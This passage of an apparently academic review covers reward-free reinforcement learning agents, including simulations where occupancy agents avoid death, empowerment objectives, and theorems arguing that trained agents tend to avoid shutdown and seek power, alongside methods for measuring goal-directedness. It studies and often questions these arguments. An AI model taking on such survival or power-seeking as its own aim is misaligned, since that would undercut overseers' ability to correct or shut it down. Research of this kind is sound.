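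Even explicit guidance had unplanned effects. When the researchers discouraged a four-legged robot from flipping, with α set to 0, it still flipped occasionally and almost always stayed near its starting point. Raising α to 0.1 eliminated the flips and restored much of the exploration. A cheetah given two instructions learned to avoid flipping but not to keep out of the area on the right. Another cheetah, with a hand-written reward for running and a penalty for flipping, struggled to move in different directions.

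### Network design and the naming of behaviours

The network's architecture also matters. The robot arm did worse with a single-network critic, and the humanoid that vaulted over a wall had 256 layers. But choosing 256 layers does not specify a vault. Of all the routes, architecture has some of the largest effects and carries the least information about what the designer wanted.

Choosing which video to show can't change what the agent did, but it can make a behaviour look more typical or more purposeful than it was. Liu and colleagues illustrated the flick and the gentle lift each with one of five training runs. Burda and colleagues reported that a curiosity-driven four-legged robot learned something like walking, but they found its exploration hard to measure and referred readers to a video.

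In the random network distillation experiments, agents that had collected all the points they could reliably get often then jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls", a name that makes it sound like bravado. They tentatively suggest that such dangerous moments are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and the agent keeps getting a novelty reward for them.

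Yang and colleagues' questionnaire partly addresses this problem. They picked ten skills from each method at random, paired them at random and gave the participants no other information. This kept the researchers from choosing the most twisted examples, although they still chose the word "twisted".

### Why influence is not the same as design

The objection is right that designers' choices shape these behaviours, but it is wrong if it treats every influence as design. All behaviour in a trained system has causes in its training, so on that view no behaviour could count as undesigned, and the word would be useless. Researchers proposed sticky actions to prevent memorisation. In doing so they made it likely that some curious agent would pace between two rooms, but it would be strange to say that they designed the pacing.

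Designers are also often bad at predicting what their choices will lead to. Liu and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting their own algorithm to fail. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many similar stories from researchers who use simulated evolution, in which programs or virtual creatures vary and the more successful ones are kept. People contributed these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such surprises are. It also warns that hindsight bias makes it hard to appreciate another person's surprise once the result is known. For example, the explanation of Breakout seems almost obvious now, but Burda and colleagues described the result as unexpected.

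### A scale from described to surprising

*What Makes a Computation Unconventional?* (2013) sets out a test of emergence that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed in 1999. The designer describes a system in terms of local interactions, and an observer who knows the design describes the system's behaviour in different terms. The behaviour is emergent if the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

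The difficulty is that people differ in what surprises them. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) accepts this and treats emergence as dependent on the observer. For reward-free agents, it would help to specify who the observer is. Imagine someone who knows the objective, the environment, the agent's inputs and the network, but has never seen the agent run. This person has to write down predictions before training starts. A behaviour then falls into one of three grades:

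- *Described*: the design states the behaviour, or a test for it.
- *Predictable from the design*: the design does not state it, but the informed observer would expect it.
- *Surprising even given the design*: the informed observer would not expect it.

The grade depends on how much detail the description of the behaviour includes. Moving the block to the other bin counts as described, but the way the arm moves it does not. The grade can also change as people learn more. The robot arm's exploration surprised its inventors in 2024, but a year later Bastankhah and colleagues, using much the same algorithm, could predict where a similar agent would go in a maze and steer it away from a room. The scale measures only how a behaviour relates to the design, so a surprising behaviour is no more likely to reflect a goal than a described one.

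The guided cheetah's upright running belongs in the first grade because the researchers supplied a test for flipping over. Some details of its gait may belong in another grade.

The curious agent's attraction to the television was predictable from the design. Burda and colleagues built the maze because they expected the television to distract the agent, and it did. The agent's pacing between two rooms was almost as predictable. They expected prediction-error agents to exploit randomness where they could, but they identified this particular trap only by watching the agent.

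The flick is the best candidate of the three for the highest grade, though the evidence is incomplete. Liu and colleagues reported being surprised that the arm succeeded at all, which is not quite the same as being surprised by the flick. Someone who knew the shape of the bins might have listed flicking as one possibility among many. To settle this, researchers could show the task to roboticists who have not seen the results and ask them how the arm will move the block.

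## Can an agent without a reward come to seek survival or power?

An agent without a reward can come to seek survival, at least in simulations. Agents whose only objective is to keep their future behaviour varied look for food when hungry and run from predators. This preference for survival depends on how the objective treats death, and a small change in how the objective counts options removes the preference. The case that agents without a reward would seek power is weaker. It rests mostly on mathematical arguments, and the best of these apply only to agents that already have goals.

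Curiosity-driven agents also avoided dying in video games, but only because dying returned them to a familiar screen. The agents in this section have a more direct reason to avoid dying.

### An objective made of future options

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call their proposal the *maximum occupancy principle*. Theories of behaviour usually treat exploration as a way to find food and other rewards. The maximum occupancy principle reverses this, so that an agent eats in order to go on moving. The value of a state s to such an agent is

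V(s) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × [α × H(A | sₜ) + β × H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)], summed from t = 0

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's action is in its state at step t. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights α and β set how much each one counts. An agent that chooses among four actions with equal probability has an action entropy of log 4, or about 1.39, and one that always takes the same action has an entropy of 0. In most of the simulations, α is 1 and β is 0, so only action entropy counts.

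Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets three conditions. Rarer paths must count for more, the measure must change smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path must be the sum of the occupancies of its steps. The proof settles which formula to use for occupancy, but it doesn't show that animals or machines try to maximise it.

When only actions count, the best policy is

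probability of an action = exp(γ × expected V of the next state) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all available actions

and V(s) is the logarithm of that sum. The agent leans towards actions that lead to states with many options, and it chooses evenly when the options are equally good.

### Why the agent avoids death

In these simulations, a dead agent has only one action, to stay where it is forever. It can't generate any more entropy, so being dead has a value of 0.

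Suppose a living agent has four actions at every step. Three of them keep it alive and facing the same choice again, and the fourth kills it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of being alive satisfies

V = log [3 × exp(0.9 × V) + exp(0.9 × 0)]

The solution is about 10.99. Each safe action contributes about 19,700 to the sum inside the brackets, and the fatal action contributes 1. The agent therefore chooses the fatal action with a probability of about 1 in 59,000.

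An agent that avoids death gives up some variety at each step, because it is effectively choosing among three actions instead of four. But an agent that chose evenly among all four would have a one-in-four chance of dying at each step, and its expected total variety would be only 4.27.

A small change to the objective removes this preference. Researchers often measure entropy relative to a default policy. If the default is to choose evenly among the available actions, the agent earns

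H(A | s) − log (number of available actions)

at each step. The most it can earn is 0, which it gets by choosing evenly. A dead agent with a single action also earns 0, so being alive is worth no more than being dead, and the agent chooses the fatal action a quarter of the time. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent with this objective into a world where it had to find food, it died very quickly.

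The table includes two more cases of the same formula. In one, the default policy still includes all four actions after death, so a dead agent loses log 4 at every step. In the other, which is imaginary, a dead agent can press any of five buttons that do nothing.

| How the objective counts options | Value of being alive | Value of being dead | Chance of choosing the fatal action |
|---|---|---|---|
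| Action entropy, with one action after death | 10.99 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| Entropy relative to an even choice among available actions | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| The same, but the default keeps four actions after death | −2.88 | −13.86 | 0.00002 |
| Action entropy, with five useless buttons after death | 15.50 | 16.09 | 0.36 |

In the third row, the original preference returns. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives are equivalent, but they find it hard to justify a default policy that includes actions the agent can't take. In the last row, the fatal action becomes the most likely of the four.

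So the agent avoids death only if the objective scores being dead below being alive. Skill discovery raised a similar problem, because an agent without a constant term in its reward could do best by ending the episode at once. Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that the occupancy agent's "survival instinct" comes from a constraint hidden in how the model divides the world into actions and states. The calculations support this view. On the scale from described to surprising, avoiding death is predictable from the design, because anyone who knew the objective and the rules for dead agents could work it out in advance.

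### Eating in order to explore

It is harder to predict what an agent will do to stay alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a world of four connected rooms, each five cells by five with food in one corner. The agent could move in eight directions or stay still. Every step used one unit of energy, food restored ten, and the agent could store up to 100. It died when its energy reached zero.

One experiment compared three agents over as many as 50,000 steps. The occupancy agent went into all four rooms, and unless the food gave very little energy, it eventually visited every cell. The random walker died before it had seen much of the world. The reward-seeking agent spent most of its time near one source of food.

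The paper's main text describes the reward-seeker as maximising food, but according to the appendix, it earned a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive and a bonus 100,000 times smaller for food, mainly to break ties. The experiment therefore compares an agent rewarded for surviving with one that survives in order to keep its options open. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers had the reward-seeker choose its actions at random 45% of the time, which gave it about the same lifespan as the occupancy agent. It still explored less, because it made random moves whether or not it was safe to do so.

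The occupancy agent wandered when it had plenty of energy, but headed for food with almost no variation when it was close to starving. The researchers also varied how much energy it could store, and it ate often when the capacity was small and seldom when the capacity was large. This is good evidence that the agent treated food as a means to something else, though it doesn't settle whether staying alive or keeping its options open counts as its goal.

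### A cat, a pole and a pet

In another simulation, the agent was a mouse with a safe home, a single source of food and a cat that tended to move towards it. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. The mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded for staying alive also lured the cat away, but it went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. The occupancy mouse ran from the cat when its own energy was high but risked capture when it was about to starve.

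Luring the cat away is a better example of an unplanned strategy than avoiding death. The designers specified the cat, the obstacle and the food, but the objective doesn't include luring the cat away.

The third simulation used a cart with a pole hinged to the top. The agent died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. An agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright, which is the safest position. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as dancing. It also went near the edge of the track, accepting brief risks for more varied movement instead of staying as safe as possible.

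The fourth simulation is the easiest to overinterpret. An agent shared a small arena with a pet that moved at random. The agent could visit a lever in one corner to open or close a fence that confined the pet but not the agent. When the objective included only action entropy, the fence was open about half the time. When the objective gave equal weight to the unpredictability of the next state, the agent left the fence open almost all the time.

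The agent frees the pet because the pet's position is part of the state whose unpredictability the agent is maximising, and a free pet is harder to predict. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some use of the lever and the pet gains freedom, but the objective gives no weight to the pet's welfare. The agent would have the same reason to release a ball that bounced at random behind the fence. An agent that wanted its surroundings to be predictable would have reason to lock the pet up.

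### When the agent cannot see whether there is food

The agents in these simulations knew the whole state of their world. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to an agent that has to act on incomplete information. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source fills and empties at random, and the agent has to visit a source to find out whether it has food. Between visits, the agent estimates the probability that each source is full and includes these estimates in the state from which it plans.

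They compared it with an agent based on *active inference*, a theory in which agents act to reduce their uncertainty and stay in preferred states. The designers gave that agent no preference among living states and a strong preference against running out of energy. They could also adjust how random its choices were.

The occupancy agent visited both food sources in 94% of its lives and made 13.3 trips between them per 1,000 steps. An active inference agent with a similar lifespan and similarly random choices made only 3.8 trips per 1,000 steps and spent 41% of its time on a food source, compared with 26% for the occupancy agent. The longest-lived active inference agent survived for 4,883 steps on average, much longer than the occupancy agent, but spent nearly all of them at a single source.

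The researchers also had to choose a cost of death for the active inference agent, and its behaviour depended strongly on that choice. This agent minimises cost, so a cost of 0 makes death attractive. With that setting and fairly random choices, the agent preferred being nearly dead to being full of energy. With a cost of about 1,382, the figure implied by its stated preference against death, it became extremely cautious. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100 in their main experiments because it produced both survival and exploration.

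Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of death at 0 for the occupancy agent too. That agent maximises a quantity that can't fall below 0, so death is its worst possible outcome. They point out that they did not tune the agent to get its behaviour, which is an advantage, although the behaviour still depends on a choice about what happens after death.

### Empowerment

The occupancy agent counts an action as an option even if it achieves nothing, which is why five useless buttons can make death attractive. *Empowerment* avoids this problem by measuring how much an agent's actions influence what happens next:

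empowerment of s = the largest possible I(action sequence; resulting state), starting from s

I is mutual information, as in skill discovery, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing among action sequences of a fixed length. If four actions lead reliably to four different states, the empowerment is log 4. It is 0 if all four lead to the same state, or if the next state is random regardless of the action. Kiefer describes the objective as a combination of variety and control, and a dead agent has neither, whether or not it still has actions to choose from.

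Agents that maximise empowerment move to places where they have a lot of influence and tend to stay there. In the four-room world, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave such an agent a five-step planning horizon. It went back and forth between a source of food and the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most cells. In the cart and pole task, the agent kept the pole nearly upright, because a small push from that position can send the pole in very different directions.

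This behaviour is much less varied than the occupancy agent's, but the comparison depends partly on the planning horizon. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the two food sources were eight moves apart and the empowerment agent planned only five moves ahead, so it could not take the other source into account. A longer horizon would have required much more computation, since each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences by five.

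Empowerment is also closer than occupancy to the ordinary meaning of power, because it depends on whether an agent's actions make a difference. An occupancy agent may meet its objective in a room where it can do many things to no effect. A capable system with an empowerment objective would have an obvious reason to resist anything that reduced its influence, but the agents in these experiments influenced little more than their own position or the angle of a pole.

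### Does learning to act well make an agent seek power?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a much broader class of agents has this objective. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI. Self-AIXI is a version that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible future.

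Hayashi and Takahashi take a term that measures the gap between Self-AIXI's current policy and the optimal one, and reinterpret it as part of an estimate of empowerment:

estimated empowerment = empowerment − gap between the two policies

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the estimate rises. They conclude that an agent improving its policy is also maximising its empowerment, so it can seek power for its own sake as well as to get more reward. In their example, two regions offer equal short-term rewards, but one gives the agent more control. An agent interested only in those rewards might have no preference, while one that values empowerment would choose the region with more control.

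The equation doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose an agent's true empowerment is 1.39 and the gap is 0.5, so the estimate is 0.89. Learning closes the gap and the estimate rises to 1.39, but the agent has no more control over the world than before. To show that learning leads to power-seeking, Hayashi and Takahashi would have to show that true empowerment rises too.

The paper describes its results as primarily conceptual and reports no experiments. Its argument assumes unlimited computing power and that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. The argument also concerns an agent that maximises reward, so we could conclude little from it about reward-free agents even if it succeeded. An agent trained explicitly to maximise empowerment would seek control for its own sake, but its designer would have chosen that objective.

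### Power as a means to other goals

According to the more familiar argument, agents will seek power because it helps them achieve almost any other goal. Philosophers call something that is useful for most goals a *convergent instrumental goal*. Survival is the standard example, since an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the argument precise. He imagines an agent with randomly chosen goals that always picks the option with the best expected result. The random choice favours no outcome and can produce any set of goals except indifference to every outcome. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, plus some others.

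Tarsney proves that such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the additional possibilities extend the old ones in every direction, the agent chooses that position with probability 1. A dead agent has only one distribution available, and a living agent can usually produce it by doing nothing, so survival normally counts as a gain in power.

The theorem applies to few real choices, because most open some possibilities and close others. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions, each with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes just one outcome does better in the first position, where it can rule that outcome out, but an agent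 that wants just one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is a half instead of a third. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can settle every case like this without information about the agent's goals.

Tarsney concludes that the argument is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and less useful in a world where even the strongest agents face rivals and seeking power is risky. He also discusses the philosophers Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad, who doubt that existing arguments establish that agents will seek power by default. Gallow points out that some definitions make it trivially true that power is valuable, which is a fair challenge to any theorem of this kind. Tarsney replies that even his simplest results have consequences, since they imply that an agent may give something up or take risks to gain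 power.

Randomly chosen goals are a poor model of a trained system's goals, because training favours some goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the reward functions that fit what an agent did in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and ask which choice is better under each of those reward functions.

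The proof starts with a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice, then swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state that the agent can revisit indefinitely. Neither state appeared in training, so the altered function fits the training equally well, but it now favours carrying on. If nine such states are available, at least nine reward functions favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours shutting down. As with the occupancy agent, the result comes from counting, because carrying on gives the agent many states to return to, while shutdown is one state that it visits once.

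The conditions are demanding. The agent must have learned a goal, and every goal that fits the training must be equally likely to be the one it learned. Rewards can't be negative, the agent must care enough about the distant future, and it must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifying assumptions that need further study. Equal likelihood seems especially doubtful, since a learning algorithm may strongly favour some goals.

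The assumption that the agent has learned a goal matters most for reward-free agents. Tarsney explicitly excludes agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. A skill-discovery agent's behaviour may be optimal for many reward functions, but that doesn't show that the agent has adopted any of them. So neither theorem can explain how an agent without a reward comes to want something. If it acquires a goal in some other way, the theorems give a reason to expect that it may also seek survival and power.

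### From calculated policies to trained ones

Most of the occupancy agents followed calculated policies instead of learning their own. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used a complete model of each small world to calculate the best policy for every state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did the same, but included the agent's estimates about food in the state. Such an agent avoids death without ever having come close to it, because its designers wrote the consequences of death into the model. These results show what the objective favours, which may differ from what a neural network would learn from experience.

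The exception is a simulated four-legged robot. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic, the reward-based algorithm from the robot-arm comparisons, but set every reward to zero. The algorithm also gives agents a bonus for unpredictable actions, which left only the occupancy objective. The robot died if its body touched the ground or rose too high. It learned to steady itself and walk, and sometimes it jumped or spun. When the researchers added a limited supply of energy and a source of food, it went directly to the food and then wandered away from it.

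This is the best evidence in this group that a trained agent can come to seek survival without a reward for it. The experiment used only one body in a simple arena, and the robot could learn during training what happened when it fell. A system that had never encountered shutdown in training would have to generalise from something else, which the experiment doesn't test. A useful next step would be to train the same robot with entropy measured relative to an even choice and see whether it stops protecting itself, as the calculated agent did.

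The result may also matter for agents that have rewards. Soft actor-critic normally adds its bonus for unpredictable actions to an ordinary reward. When that bonus is positive and death ends the episode, the agent has a small incentive to stay alive that its designer may not have intended.

There is no comparable evidence that agents without a reward come to seek power. None of these agents could gain control over another agent that resisted, or prevent a person from switching it off. The closest case is the lever that controlled the pet's fence. The agent that cared only about its own actions used the lever because opening and closing the fence gave it another action to take.

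## When does a behaviour show that a system has a goal?

An observer can find a goal to fit anything an agent does. Suppose an agent walks clockwise round the eight-cell maze forever. This policy would be optimal if every clockwise step earned a reward of 1. It would also be optimal if nothing earned any reward, since every policy would then be equally good. A reward of the first kind can be defined for any fixed routine, and the absence of reward fits even an agent that chooses each step by tossing a coin.

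*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the second trick in terms of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome much as a reward function does. If the function is allowed to be constant, every variable in a model counts as an agent. This description makes no false predictions because it makes no predictions worth checking. Abel and Ho report a theorem that ordinary reward functions can't express every goal, but it doesn't rule out such descriptions. The theorem concerns a designer who wants one set of policies to rank above all others, whereas an observer explaining a single policy can always find a reward function that fits it.

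A perfect fit is therefore no evidence of a goal, so the proof that idealised skills are each optimal for some reward does little to show that they have goals. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* suggests looking at what a system does in new circumstances, and compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One works out its best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a table. They make exactly the same moves, so no number of ordinary games would distinguish them. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, while the second loses to almost anyone. Saying that the first program is trying to win correctly predicts how it plays under the new rules.

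### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned his idea into a number, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a candidate utility function.
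2. Work out how an agent with that utility function would act at each level of competence, assuming that its choices are otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level of competence that best predicts the real behaviour, and measure how much better its predictions are than random guessing.

For a single decision, the second step gives

probability of an action = exp(β × its expected utility) ÷ sum of exp(β × expected utility) over all the actions

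where β stands for competence. An agent with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always makes the best choice. The score is then

goal-directedness = average of [log(predicted probability of the action taken) − log(1 ÷ number of actions)], using the best β

Suppose a mouse at a junction turns towards cheese 90% of the time. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is log 3, or about 1.10, because this makes the predicted probability exactly 0.9. The average log probability is then 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or −0.33, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse therefore scores about 0.37 *nats* (the unit of information based on natural logarithms) on the cheese hypothesis. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two actions. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that turns towards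 the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19.

The score measures evidence against random behaviour. At 0.37 nats, each turn multiplies the odds in favour of cheese-seeking over coin-tossing by about 1.44 on average, so ten turns multiply them by about 40. But coin-tossing is a weak rival. A mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese by reflex would get the same score. So would a mouse that turned away from the cheese 90% of the time, because β can be negative. (MacDermott and colleagues note that adding a minus sign to the score would fix this.)

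The measure deals with both tricks from the maze. A constant utility function predicts only random behaviour, so it scores 0. The investigator rules out rewards for whatever the agent happens to do by defining utility over outcomes and leaving out the agent's own actions.

The choice of outcomes therefore matters a lot. If we attach rewards only to the cells of the maze, no reward favours endless laps, because the agent would do best to find the best cell and stay there, unless every cell has the same reward. If we attach rewards to the direction of each step, the laps fit perfectly. But the direction of a step is almost the same thing as the action, so this is very close to the first trick.

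MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only on policies for a small grid called CliffWorld, where an agent crosses from one corner to another near a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards 0. When they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the real reward also fell, because an easier task gives less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and its behaviour looked like pursuit of those squares alone.

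### Missing cheese, kinds of cheese and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections concern cases where an agent's actions can't affect whether it reaches its goal. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may behave just like one wandering at random. Likewise, a mouse can't show that it wants to reach a black hole if both turns lead there.

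MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent always scores 0 for a utility it can't influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. The best answer is that the score measures evidence of goal-directedness, and MacDermott and colleagues accept that an agent can be goal-directed even without such evidence.

That answer is reasonable, but it means the measure can miss a goal's influence on behaviour. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave their agent an imaginary goal, it explored all four rooms of its maze. It would have scored 0 for reaching the goal, since no such place existed, yet the goal's vector influenced where it went. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by making the goal reachable and watching what changes. Everitt and others have also proposed first estimating what an agent can do, then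 checking whether it uses those capabilities for the task.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. We can always add another condition to the description of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell the versions apart.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) defines a goal as a ranking of possible experiences, in which some experiences count as equivalent. If someone only wants to reach the park, every route there is equivalent, but if they also want coffee, the routes that pass a café form a separate group. On this definition, how specific a goal is depends on which differences matter to the agent. An experimenter can test whether the type of cheese matters to a mouse by swapping cheddar for brie and seeing whether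 the mouse still comes.

Each such experiment settles one distinction and leaves many others open. This limits how fully we can describe a goal, but it doesn't make the distinctions any less real. For example, some StarCraft teams received a complete description of one winning state, and a researcher could offer them a choice between killing the last enemy and matching some irrelevant detail of that state.

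The third problem arises when agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that can both smell the cheese, watch each other and move at the same moment. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, which creates a loop in the causal diagram, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires a diagram without loops. Game theory can handle such cases, but it needs further assumptions about how the mice reason, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A practical response is to hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's surroundings, but the resulting score applies only when the first mouse follows that policy. This limitation matters for teams, though most of the reward-free agents that researchers have studied act alone.

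Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the measures may be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions clearly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends them on similar terms. It argues that the measures make the observer's interpretation explicit, but acknowledges that a high score doesn't prove that a particular objective is the agent's own.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists separate goals from habits with a method called *outcome devaluation*, which does not depend on a good fit. Bouton (2021) explains it in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets away from the lever, together with an injection that makes it ill, so it comes to dislike the pellets. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer produces anything.

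The last detail is essential because the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. If it presses less than a rat that had the pellets and the injection on separate days, it must remember that the lever used to produce pellets and take into account that it no longer wants them. If it presses as often as before, psychologists call the pressing a *habit*, which may continue even though the rat would refuse a pellet. Experimenters have used the test since the 1980s, and *Place vs. Response Learning* describes how to apply it to running in mazes.

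*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) describes a gentler version with 27 mice. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Before each test, they could drink their fill of either the flavour they had worked for or the other one. Mice with two days of training on the final reward schedule pressed less if they had just drunk the flavour they had worked for. Mice with seven days pressed about as much in both cases. When the researchers inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, the heavily trained mice became sensitive to the outcome again, so their habit had apparently not erased what they knew about the lever.

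Practice alone does not determine whether an action becomes a habit. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to produce a habit, but in another of his laboratory's experiments, rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054. Pressing produced pellets for these rats only while a 30-second tone was playing, and about half the tones passed without one. When at least one pellet came during every tone, rats formed habits. Bouton suggests that animals keep attending to what they are doing while the reward is uncertain. Habits can turn back into goal-directed actions after an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings.

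An animal can also fail the devaluation test because it has had too little training. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats ignored devaluation after two or eight sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. A single failure therefore doesn't show that a learner once had a goal and lost it through repetition.

### A devaluation test for an agent without rewards

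A reward-free agent has no reward to remove, so the experimenter can adapt the test by removing whatever an outcome contributes to the training objective.

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, have proposed a devaluation experiment for machines that learn from rewards, though they have not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, make the outcome worthless in a separate phase, and then test both copies without feedback. The four-legged robot that learned to walk and find food with every reward set to zero would be a good subject for a similar experiment:

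1. Train the robot in an arena with red food in one corner and blue food in another. Both restore energy. Save one copy early in training and one late.
2. Put each copy in a separate pen with red food that no longer restores energy, and let it learn from this. Put a duplicate of each copy in a similar pen where the red food still works.
3. Return all the copies to the arena with little energy, and switch off learning.
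4. Record which food each copy approaches, and stop the test before it eats.

If only the copies that found red food to be useless now prefer blue, the robot's approach to red food depended on the food being useful. If they still go to red food as often as their duplicates do, the approach is a habit. If all the copies wander aimlessly, the time in the pen has probably disrupted their training, and the result shows nothing about goals.

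The robot might well fail. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a common interpretation of the animal experiments, in which goal-directed control uses a model of what actions lead to, while habitual control is *model-free* and relies on stored values for the actions themselves. The robot was trained with soft actor-critic, which is model-free, so what it learns in the pen may do little to change its behaviour in the arena. Training would still have led it to seek food for the sake of its future options, but the finished policy would not be checking whether the food still served that purpose.

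The test would be pointless for the occupancy agents whose policies Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated, because the experimenter would decide the result. The agent will adjust to a change in the food if the experimenter recalculates the policy, but not if the experimenter keeps the old one.

Schulz and Scheuber warn that behaviour alone reveals little in simple tasks, because an agent can solve them in many ways. They would also silence the pathway that links a cue directly to a response, much as Manusky and colleagues inhibited part of the brain. If an overly strong habit had made the agent insensitive to the outcome, its sensitivity should then return. This test only works if researchers can find separate parts of the network for habits and for knowledge of outcomes.

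In theory, an experimenter who can design new environments could identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof of this, but the proof assumes that the agent's situation is fully observable, that the agent always acts optimally, and that it generalises perfectly to new environments. Trained robots seldom come close to optimal action or perfect generalisation.

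### Finding plans inside a Sokoban player

Looking inside the agent offers another kind of evidence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent had learned with a reward, so the study shows how to look for plans but doesn't show whether reward-free agents have them.

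The agent was model-free, and nobody had built a planning procedure into it. Its memory had the same eight-by-eight layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Bush and colleagues suspected that these numbers encoded the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. For each, the possible values were up, down, left, right and never.

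To check, the researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Together, the probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples the agent seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to abandon a route that was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, the routes in its memory predicted its later actions better.

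A probe can detect information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's memory. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at the squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar length. They used 200 puzzles for each kind of route.

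| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked better than random vectors in every case, though the random ones worked surprisingly often and their success varied widely from one set to another. The evidence is strongest for the agent's own route and weakest for boxes in the first layer.

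Bush and colleagues found and changed the agent's strategy, but the outcome stayed the same, since the agent still had to get every box onto a target. This is what we would expect if the plan served a goal, but it doesn't show how the network represents that goal. A more direct test would make the network represent a target on an empty square, and check whether the agent pushes a box there.

### Testing three reward-free agents

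Researchers have tested reward-free agents unevenly. The table covers what published experiments show about the single-goal agent, one DIAYN skill and the entropy-seeking occupancy agent.

| Agent | Prediction score | Changing the outcome | Looking inside |
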